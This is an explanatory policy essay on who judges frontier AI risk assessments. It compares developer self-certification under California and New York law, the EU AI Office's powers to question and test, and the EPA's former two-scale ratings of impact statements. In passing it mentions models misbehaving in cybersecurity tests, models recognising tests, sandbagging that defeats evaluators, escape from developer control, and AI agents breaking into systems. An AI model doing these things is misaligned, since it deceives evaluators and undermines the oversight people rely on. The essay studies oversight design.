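# Who Judges Frontier AI Risk Assessments: Regulator Scrutiny and Developer Self-Certification

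## What it means to judge a frontier AI risk assessment

A frontier AI risk assessment is a developer's written account of the severe harms that one of its AI models could cause or help someone cause. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, which only a handful of companies build. The harms are on the scale of a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and they include a model escaping its developer's control. The developer tests the model, describes its safeguards and concludes how much risk remains.

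Companies first wrote these documents voluntarily. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lawmakers noted that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. They also said that not every developer reported enough. SB 53 made the practice mandatory. The European Union's AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) impose similar duties, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, also lists Illinois as having such a law.

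All of these laws have the developer write the risk assessment, but they differ on who decides whether it is good enough. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and run its own tests on the model. California and New York mostly leave the judgement to the developer and punish missing or false statements, while Illinois will require an independent audit from 2028. US environmental law has a much older approach to the same problem. A federal agency that wants to build a dam, for example, writes an environmental impact statement (EIS), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comments on it publicly.

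### What an assessment contains

A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. A card for version 5.2 followed in November. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which answers more questions about biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted customers. The card runs to more than 200 pages, and about thirty of them cover the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's own policy. Much of the rest is about other subjects, such as coding benchmarks, political bias, and the model's own welfare.

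The catastrophic-risk chapter uses capability thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, acknowledged some uncertainty about this, and kept the previous model's biological safeguards. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low because it judged the model to be still well below its human researchers. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

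Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Outside evaluators examined some versions of the model, and the company considered their findings in its launch decision.

A system card accompanies a release, but Anthropic also writes periodic reports that cover several models together, including unreleased ones, and these look more like legal briefs. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Judging such a report therefore means judging an argument, and some of its steps are much easier to check than others.

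The evidence is also getting harder to collect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model, "Model 2", than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Once every new model scores near the maximum, evaluators can't use the scores to judge how dangerous a model is.

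### Complete, adequate, acceptable

"Is this assessment good enough?" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Judging a risk assessment can mean checking whether the document contains every item the rules require. Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report on a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the developer took to follow its own framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report. Anyone can check for completeness by comparing the card with the statute.

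Judging a frontier AI risk assessment can mean deciding whether it is adequate. An adequate assessment covers the relevant risks and has enough sound evidence for its conclusion. A document can have all the right headings and still be inadequate because the tests under them were poor.

Judging a risk assessment can also mean deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That question is about the model and what people stand to gain or lose from it, so someone can find the risk unacceptable and still think the assessment is excellent.

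Suppose a company called Halden wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur make a dangerous toxin. Halden gives the model a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory technique. The model does worse than trained biologists, and Halden concludes that the risk is low. Its report is complete because it includes every item on the statutory list. But Halden tested a version of the model that refuses questions about toxins, and it marked every refusal as a wrong answer, so the score shows almost nothing about what the model knows. The assessment is inadequate even if the model happens to be harmless.

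Suppose instead that Halden does the work properly. It removes the model's refusals and asks 60 amateurs to attempt a safe procedure of similar difficulty, half of them with the model's help. Twelve succeed with the model and three without it. Halden reports that the model makes an amateur about four times as likely to succeed, shows that its filters stop most but not all such requests, and releases the model anyway. This assessment is complete, and the evidence supports its conclusion. A reader who thinks the risk is far too high can object to the release, but not to the assessment. If Halden had left out whether outsiders took part in the testing, the assessment would have failed, but only on completeness.

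Something close to the first half of this story happened in 2026. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

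The main problem was a survey. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the automated tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied on the opinions of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous vote for it would have been weak support for a finding of "very low". Five people at first chose a higher answer, and after going back to them Anthropic concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to give the reassuring answer in such a conversation, although it had no particular reason to think that this had happened. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also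 objected that Anthropic had counted one person who never directly answered the question as a "no".

METR concluded that the risk was very low largely from evidence outside the assessment. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. An inadequate assessment is weak evidence about the risk in either direction, and its conclusion may still well be true.

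METR gives three separate marks. "Adequacy of information" covers only whether the developer explained the evidence clearly, "analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning holds up, and the third mark covers whether METR believes the claim. Here, "adequacy" is broader and covers both clarity and rigour. In the updated review, METR agreed with Anthropic's central claim and found the information sufficient, but found significant issues with the rigour.

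The distinction also affects who is fit to judge. A clerk can check completeness, but judging adequacy takes people who know how to test models, and they will usually need material that the developer has not published. Acceptability depends on how much weight one gives to a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster, and skill at testing models gives no special authority on that question. The EPA's old rating system likewise graded the project separately from the quality of the statement.

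### Who has to write one

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but need not summarise any risk assessment. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear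 weapon, carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds as California's law and nearly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The changes between the two brought the act closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

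The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of new models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the act, a systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on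 the models.

These definitions affect what a complete assessment has to include. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. California's definition does not include it, so an assessment that left it out could be complete under California's definition but incomplete under the EU code. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 does report a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign targeting simulated people, which the company classed as inconclusive.

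In California, the transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available for outsiders to use. If the model stays inside the company, as Anthropic intended for Model 2, the developer instead sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES keeps these summaries confidential, so the public may have nothing to judge for such models.

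### Six questions for comparing the regimes

Any arrangement for judging these assessments has to settle six matters, whether or not its designers thought about them all.

1. Who writes the assessment? In practice this is the developer, which has the model and the test results. The author also chooses which dangers to test for, and that choice can matter more than any single result.

2. Who judges it? The answer may differ for completeness, adequacy and acceptability. Adequacy is where the regimes differ most.

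3. Against what standard? The judge may apply a statute, an industry code or the developer's own framework. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the August report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Vague thresholds make this sort of dispute hard to settle. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's decision that its November model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. He rejected the company's parallel decision about automated research.

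4. With what access? METR's recent work for Anthropic covers much of the range. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, it had access to the model through the ordinary programming interface and some information from the company. For its review of the research section of the August report, METR saw a private version of the document and extensive internal data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone and called their review relatively lightweight.

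5. Does the public get to see the verdict? Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It did not, and it made no redactions. For the research section it had a right to redact non-public information, and METR had a right to disclose that it had done so. A reader who sees only favourable reviews would want to know which of these terms applied.

6. What follows from a bad verdict? The answer could be a fine, a delayed release, a demand for more tests, or some embarrassment. METR's unfavourable review of the February report had no legal force, and Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months by the time it appeared.

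The first two questions already separate the regimes:

| Regime | Who writes | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| EPA review of impact statements | The federal agency responsible for the project | The EPA, in public comments |
| European Union | The model's provider | The AI Office |
| California | The developer | The developer |
| New York | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer, with an independent auditor from 2028 |

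The entries for California and New York need a qualification. State officials there can act against a missing report or a false statement, so outsiders do judge completeness and honesty. A court may also judge adequacy indirectly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". If a company sincerely declared a risk to be low based on Halden's first quiz, a court could still have to ask whether anyone could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from it.

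## How the US Environmental Protection Agency reviews and rates impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The action can be building a dam or a highway, but it is often granting a permit for something a private company wants to build. The agency in charge, called the lead agency, both writes the statement and makes the final decision, so an agency that favors a project also describes the harm it would do.

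In 1970 Congress added an outside check, section 309 of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to review other agencies' major actions, proposed regulations and proposed legislation, comment in writing on their environmental impact, and publish the comments. If the EPA finds an action "unsatisfactory from the standpoint of public health or welfare or environmental quality", it must publish that finding and refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office that oversees NEPA. Section 309 does not give the EPA power to stop the action.

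### From draft to decision

From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations set the procedure for all agencies. A lead agency began with "scoping", asking other agencies and the public which problems it should study. It then published a draft statement that compared the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing, and invited comments. The EPA had most of its influence at this stage, because the lead agency could still do more work before deciding.

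The EPA reviewed impact statements under its 1984 manual, *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Federal Actions Impacting the Environment*. Reviewers normally had 45 days to comment on a draft. Regional offices led most reviews, and headquarters led those that were highly controversial or nationally significant. One principal reviewer collected comments from specialists elsewhere in the EPA and wrote the comment letter. Before sending a harsh letter, the EPA had to warn the lead agency, and for the worst ratings it also had to try to arrange a meeting. The lead agency could use the meeting to correct the EPA's misunderstandings of the project, but it couldn't negotiate the rating, because the EPA wanted its review to stay independent.

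The lead agency then wrote a final statement, in which it had to respond to the comments by improving the analysis or explaining why it had not. The EPA usually had 30 days to review this version. At this stage, reviewers focused more on the project's remaining impacts than on the quality of the document. After the lead agency published its decision, the EPA could check whether the decision included the promised protective measures.

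If the EPA still considered the project unsatisfactory, it had 25 days from the announcement of the final statement to refer it to the Council. Reviewers had five days to form a preliminary view, and within ten they had to brief senior officials and tell the lead agency that a referral was possible. Only the lead agency, with which the EPA was in dispute, could extend the deadline. The Council could then mediate, publish recommendations or pass the dispute to the President. The EPA reserved referral for cases in which everything else had failed, and has rarely used it.

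### The two scales

Under the 1984 manual the EPA also gave every draft a rating. Letters stood for the environmental impact of the project:

| Rating | Name | What the reviewers had found |
|---|---|---|
| LO | Lack of Objections | No impacts that call for substantive changes. Reviewers may still suggest protective measures that need only minor changes. |
| EC | Environmental Concerns | Impacts that the agency should avoid in order to protect the environment fully. This may mean changing the project or adding protective measures. |
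| EO | Environmental Objections | Significant impacts that the agency should avoid in order to protect the environment adequately. This may mean substantial changes, another alternative, or no project at all. |
| EU | Environmentally Unsatisfactory | Impacts so serious that the project must not proceed as proposed. |

Numbers stood for the adequacy of the draft statement:

| Rating | Name | What the reviewers had found |
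|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adequate | The draft sets out the impacts of the preferred option and of the reasonable alternatives. It needs no more data or analysis, though reviewers may suggest clarifications. |
| 2 | Insufficient Information | The draft lacks information that reviewers need for a full assessment, or it omits a less harmful alternative within the range it studied. The agency should fill the gap in the final statement. |
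| 3 | Inadequate | The draft does not properly assess potentially significant impacts, or it omits a reasonable alternative outside the range it studied. The gaps are so large that the agency should publish a new draft for comment. |

The manual also listed grounds for the two harshest letter ratings, EO and EU. Reviewers could give an EO for a possible breach of a national environmental standard, a breach of the lead agency's own environmental requirements or of EPA policy, serious degradation that a feasible change would prevent, or a bad precedent for later projects. An EU required one of those grounds and at least one further condition: a substantive or long-lasting breach, impacts of unusual severity, duration or extent where no standard applied, or a threat of national importance.

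Reviewers could use only some combinations of letters and numbers. LO took no number, EC took a 1 or 2, and EO and EU took any number. A 3 could also be given without letters. The rating determined the follow-up. An LO required none, and an EC required only a phone call. An EO-1 or EO-2 required a phone call before the letter went out and a meeting afterwards, and anything worse required meetings both before and after. For an EU or a 3, a senior official at headquarters had to clear the letter, and the Council received a copy.

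The two scales matter because a single grade would not show the agency whether to redesign the project or rewrite the statement. Suppose an agency writes a careful, candid statement about a reservoir that would destroy an important wetland. A rating of EU-1 would mean that the agency needs a different reservoir and that more research would be a waste of money. An EC-2 for another project would mean roughly that the project needs modest changes and the agency should fill the gaps in its analysis.

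Separate scales also stopped an agency from using a thin statement to hide a bad project. Reviewers had to base the letter rating on the project's overall impact, including any impact the draft had neglected. They could use other documents or visit the site to assess that impact, but had to name their sources in the comment letter.

These scales correspond to the acceptability and the adequacy of a frontier AI risk assessment. The EPA's reviewers were mainly looking for environmental damage and examined the quality of the analysis only as far as that purpose required, which is why an LO carried no number. METR's verdict on Anthropic's February risk report, that the risk was very low but the reasoning weak, would be something like an "LO-2", a rating the EPA did not have. That combination matters for AI because a developer that uses weak methods on a harmless model will probably use them again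 on the next one, which may not be harmless.

### Keystone XL

The EPA's letters on the Keystone XL pipeline show how it graded a project that it reviewed several times. TransCanada, a Canadian company, wanted to carry crude oil from Alberta's oil sands to Oklahoma and Texas. Because the pipeline would cross the border, it needed approval from the US State Department, which therefore wrote the impact statement. The department published its first draft in April 2010.

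EPA (2010) replied to two assistant secretaries of state on 16 July. A blog, Madville Times (2010), quoted its main finding, that the draft did not give enough scope or detail "to fully inform decision makers and the public". The EPA wanted more on the need for the pipeline, greenhouse gas emissions, air pollution at the refineries that would receive the oil, and spills. It also asked about wetlands, migratory birds and the effects on disadvantaged communities. A year later, EPA (2011) told the department that the draft's rating was "Inadequate-3", which is a 3 on the grid with no letter for the project.

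As a rating of 3 calls for, the State Department collected more information and, in April 2011, published a supplemental draft for another round of public comment. The EPA praised this decision in its letter of 6 June 2011 and raised the draft's rating from "inadequate" to "insufficient information", a 2, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Smacks State Department Again*. The EPA now also objected to the project because it had found significant impacts that the department must avoid. Torrence (2011), a lawyer at Jenner & Block, reported the letter under the heading of environmental objections. On the grid, environmental objections and a 2 make an EO-2.

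The document had improved, but the EPA appeared harsher about the pipeline. The first draft had left out so much that the EPA gave no letter rating in 2010, while the fuller draft included enough information for the EPA to object. A reader who saw only one overall grade might have thought that nothing had changed.

The department finished its statement in August 2011, but the pipeline did not get its permit. TransCanada applied again with a new route through Nebraska, and the State Department wrote another supplemental draft, which EPA (2013) reviewed on 22 April 2013. The EPA again rated the draft EO and 2, according to Common Dreams' *In Hopeful Sign, EPA Slams State Department for 'Insufficient' KXL Review* (2013). It questioned the market analysis behind the department's claim that the pipeline would not significantly affect greenhouse gas emissions. It also asked for more on how spills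 of diluted bitumen, the heavy product of the oil sands, differ from ordinary oil spills. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA critiques Keystone XL draft supplemental EIS* (2013) adds that the EPA wanted a closer look at other routes, including one near the existing Keystone pipeline, and that it thought the new draft had strengthened the analysis.

Two drafts of different quality thus got the same rating of 2. The rating covered everything from a statement with one missing table to one with a doubtful central argument, and readers had to read the EPA's letter to find out which it was.

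The State Department answered, as Inter Press Service reported, that it had always planned to do more analysis and incorporate the comments before issuing the final version. Whether it did so is disputed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental campaign group that opposed the pipeline, argued in *EPA Unlikely to Buy Argument that Keystone XL Will Not Worsen Climate* that the final supplement failed to deal with concerns the EPA had raised in 2010, 2011 and 2013. No public rating could have settled the dispute. The EPA published its ratings of drafts, but it rated final statements, on which decisions rested, only for internal purposes.

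There was also a complaint from the other side. Zhong (2011), on a Columbia Law School blog, quoted a Deutsche Bank energy analyst who thought each of the EPA's requests reasonable, but feared that together they created "a nearly impossible-to-achieve assessment". The analyst's worry was that the State Department could be tied up indefinitely, either answering the requests or defending a lawsuit that relied on them. The concern is fair, because the definition of a 1 leaves a lot of room for judgement about how much analysis is enough, and a reviewer who dislikes a project can always ask for another study. In the EPA's defence, its rating improved when the department did the analysis it had asked for.

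It is harder to say how much of the improvement the EPA caused, because the department received many other comments on the 2010 draft and the EPA credited the new analysis to those as well as its own. The EPA also had no say in whether the permit was granted. President Obama refused it in 2015, President Trump granted it in 2017 and President Biden revoked it in 2021.

### Why the EPA dropped the grades

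On 22 October 2018 Brittany Bolen, the EPA's associate administrator for policy, told staff in a memorandum to stop issuing ratings. *Changes to EPA's Environmental Review Rating Process* (2018) gives the fullest account of the reasons. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff and appointees, wrote it with a similar group, Save EPA, and both opposed the change.

Bolen reportedly argued that other agencies had become better at writing draft statements and found the comments more useful than the grades. Reviewers could signal a possible referral in the wording of the letter. Some people thought that EPA offices applied the grades inconsistently, and the grades confused agencies and the public. Bolen also argued that dropping the grades would help everyone concentrate on solving problems, and that early contact with agencies mattered more than a final grade.

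Some of this is fair. Fred Wagner, a lawyer at the firm Venable, said the grades "stopped being helpful a long time ago" because the vast majority were "environmental concerns" (Venable 2018). A grade that nearly every project gets carries little information. But the change also had a political side. Industry groups had long wanted it, according to Venable's *E&E News quotes Fred Wagner on the White House discontinuance* (2018), and the White House had proposed abolishing the EPA's section 309 review.

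The former staff replied that nobody had meant the grades to replace the comments, and that a bad grade got the attention of senior officials who would never read a technical letter. They also disputed the point about early contact. In their experience, agencies came to the EPA early because they wanted to avoid a bad rating later. They objected that the EPA had not asked the public first and had provided no standard wording to replace the grades, which would make its letters less consistent.

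Neither side offered much evidence. The former staff asked the EPA to publish the record behind its assertions, but their own case rested on experience. In 2019 the Center for Biological Diversity, another campaign group, announced in *Lawsuit Seeks Info on Trump Administration Eliminating Environmental Grades* that it had sued for the documents. The critics are more convincing on the narrower question of what the public lost. NRDC's *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* called the system "simple, edifying and useful to the press and public", and the coverage of Keystone XL supports this, since reporters led with the grades.

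The EPA's rating system was easy to drop because it existed only in agency guidance, not in law, so one official could end it with a memorandum. The EPA's web page *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria* still described the system in the present tense in January 2021.

The EPA waited almost five years to write a replacement. Under EPA's *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Major Federal Actions* (2023), reviewers expressed one of four levels of concern in words: "no concerns", "concerns", "inadequate" or "unsatisfactory". They could combine levels in one letter, so they could still call a statement inadequate and a project unsatisfactory. Milder cases became harder to interpret because "concerns" covers worries about the environment "and/or" deficiencies in the document, which the old ratings EC and 2 had kept separate.

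The 2023 manual also weakened the EPA's 1984 rule against negotiating its ratings. The EPA told reviewers who wanted to call a project unsatisfactory to meet the lead agency before sending the letter, to "discuss and resolve" the recommendation. This may well produce better projects, because the lead agency can promise changes at the meeting, but the harshest finding may also be dropped before the public hears of it.

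### What the changes of 2025 and 2026 left

Three more changes followed within about 18 months, and each took away part of the structure around the EPA's review.

The first concerned the Council's regulations. President Carter ordered agencies to follow them in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). The Council then withdrew the regulations, which had lasted from 1978 to 2025, according to a letter from several states to the Department of Agriculture (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). Agencies must still obey NEPA, which requires them to obtain comments from other agencies with relevant expertise. But no government-wide rules now set out the draft, the response to comments or the 25-day window for referral, so each lead agency follows its own procedures. This matters most to the EPA at the draft stage, because it can do little to improve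 a statement that it first sees in finished form.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court held that the board should have said more about the oil wells the railway would encourage and the refineries that would process the oil. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of its own. It also held that courts must defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a statement needs, and that a flawed statement does not automatically invalidate the approval.

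The ruling did not change section 309, but it probably makes the EPA's letters less powerful. An agency that ignored the EPA used to risk a judge later reading the EPA's criticism and sending the statement back, as the Deutsche Bank analyst feared. Judges who defer to the lead agency are less likely to send a statement back. The ruling would also have given the State Department a good reply on Keystone XL, where the EPA had asked about emissions at the refineries at the other end of the pipeline.

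The EPA then narrowed its own role on 24 June 2026. In *Clean Air Act Section 309 and National Environmental Policy Act Section 102(2)(C)*, its deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), instructed reviewers to keep their comments within the environmental statutes that the EPA administers, such as the Clean Water Act. Fotouhi also told them to avoid broad policy preferences and not to ask for more analysis of hypothetical impacts that break no legal requirement. Fotouhi said the EPA could choose not to comment at all, although the 2023 manual had committed it to commenting on every draft.

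In a news release of the same day, EPA (2026) accused earlier administrations of using long letters to obstruct projects they disliked. One example is a 16-page letter about a coal mine that recommended linking the analysis to the national goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. The complaint has some merit, because a reviewer with no limit on its subject matter can delay almost anything. However, the examples show only that the EPA's letters were long and wide-ranging. The release says that one such project "was never completed" but does not show that the letter was the reason. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *What You Should Know About EPA's Recent Actions to Narrow Scope* calls the memorandum a significant policy shift. EPA reviewers would find it much harder today to write the 2013 letter on Keystone XL, which argued at length about oil markets and greenhouse gases.

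Much of the review process remains. The EPA still publishes its comments. Fotouhi told reviewers to state clearly whether a comment is about the adequacy of the analysis or the project's compliance with environmental law, so the comments still make the old distinction in words. Reviewers should still look for missing analysis and poorly supported conclusions. In a guide that accompanied the memorandum, EPA (2026) confirmed that the Administrator can still refer a project to the Council. Lead agencies still file their statements with the EPA, under its 1977 agreement with the Council. Neither the guide nor the memorandum mentions the 2023 manual, so it is unclear whether reviewers should keep using its four levels of concern.

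The version of the review that ran from 1984 to 2018 is therefore the main one worth comparing with AI regulation. The present version has no grades and covers fewer subjects, and lead agencies now have less to fear from the courts.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A public agency usually writes the impact statement, even when a private company wants the project. TransCanada stood to profit from Keystone XL, but the State Department wrote the statement and the government made the decision. The EPA was thus the second public body to look at the pipeline. An AI developer sponsors the project, writes the assessment and makes the decision itself, so a government reviewer would be the first outsider with any official standing. One could conclude that outside review matters more for AI than for pipelines, since the State Department had no oil to sell and still produced a draft that the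 EPA rated 3. On the other hand, a developer knows its own model far better than the State Department knew the oil sands, so an outsider may have less to add.

Another difference is that the EPA and the agencies it reviews all answer to the President. This makes cooperation easier, because the EPA can ask for a meeting and take a dispute up through the ranks without lawyers. It also makes the review fragile, as the memoranda of 2018 and 2026 show. The EPA also does not apply the section 309 process to its own impact statements. A regulator of AI companies is separate from the firms it judges, but it has to expect them to resist its demands in court, which another federal agency is unlikely to do.

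The EPA also has no veto, and its comments do not bind the lead agency. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), which Fotouhi quotes, a federal appeals court explained that the lead agency "does not have to follow EPA's comments slavishly" but does have to take them seriously. The EPA's record is evidence about what public criticism can do without the power to block or fine, but it provides little evidence about a regulator with such powers, which the EU has given to its AI Office.

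The timing also differs. Under the Council's old rules, a lead agency published a draft, waited for comments, and could not normally decide until 30 days after the final statement. California and New York ask for a transparency report by the time the model comes out but don't require a public draft. A 45-day comment period would be a heavy burden for companies that release a new model every couple of months, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 that November. Without one, criticism comes after the product is already on sale, as METR's did for Opus 4.6.

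EPA reviewers could check much of an impact statement without the lead agency's help, because they had their own specialists and their own standards for clean air and water, and they could visit the site. Reviewers of frontier models have few agreed standards to apply, and they cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access or the law requires the developer to.

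## The case for a regulator that can question and test: the EU AI Office

The EPA could publicly criticize a federal project but could not stop it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, works under almost the opposite mix of powers. It can demand documents and test a model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then fine the provider or make it withdraw the model. Neither has to publish its findings. Most of the formal powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office.

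### Why supporters want a public judge

Supporters of this arrangement argue that developers have a financial stake in the results of their own risk assessments. A company that finds its new model too dangerous to release loses money while its competitors carry on. EU officials have warned that fierce competition leads companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times story summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This stake can affect an assessment even if the developer doesn't lie, because the developer chooses which tests to run and what to do about an awkward result, as Anthropic did with its staff survey on Opus 4.6.

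In November 2026 three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made this argument to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they wrote that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build up its ability to check those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results.

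Supporters also argue that nobody can check an assessment just by reading it. A reader of Halden's first report could not tell that the company had marked refusals as wrong answers without access to the transcripts or the model.

Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, made a more technical version of this argument to the Commission. An evaluator who reaches a model only through an application programming interface (API) can send it questions and read the answers. A model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, will then look much like one that lacks the skill. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which warned that METR's setup was "not robust to sandbagging".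 An evaluator with the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, can look inside the model or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Neither method is fully reliable yet, but an evaluator with only API access cannot try either.

Anthropic could have ignored METR's criticism of the evidence on Opus 4.6, but Commission officials stress that they can do more than criticize. In September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human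 direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some academics have urged the Commission to make full use of its powers, in a letter whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Russell, according to CERNAI, an Italian research center.

These powers may also change what companies do even if the Commission rarely uses them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, Meta and others soon after that law took effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission was asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. That is plausible, though Christoph gives no measurements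 to support it.

Much of this case would support any outsider with good access, such as an independent auditor. But a regulator doesn't need the company's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto one of METR's reviews, and any company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. A company that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

The argument about stakes also applies to the regulator, although less strongly. The AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it. The duties of the office's new lead scientific adviser cover "innovation and adoption" alongside testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An office with both jobs could be tempted to judge a popular model leniently, but it doesn't lose revenue when a release is delayed.

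### Questions before tests

The AI Office prefers to talk to providers before it uses any formal power. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a set of answers for companies, calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the AI Office and providers discuss how the providers assess and limit systemic risks. The AI Office may turn to its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

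The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It may ask for the documents that the act obliges a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. That would include the transcripts of Halden's quiz. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company stays responsible for what they send.

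According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office titled its first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term and gives the Commission two ways to ask for information. A company may leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission adopts a formal decision instead, the company must answer. The Commission can then fine it for failing to answer or for answering incompletely, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

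The AI Act does not make this distinction for information requests. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. On that wording, a company that ignores a "simple" request risks a fine, a risk it would not take in a competition case. The company might still argue that the Commission can fine it only if a formal decision backs the request. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), which sets the rules for the AI Office's scientific panel, gives that argument some support because it refers to a "decision" to issue a request on the panel's behalf. The Act is clearer about access to a model, because the Commission must adopt a decision to get it.

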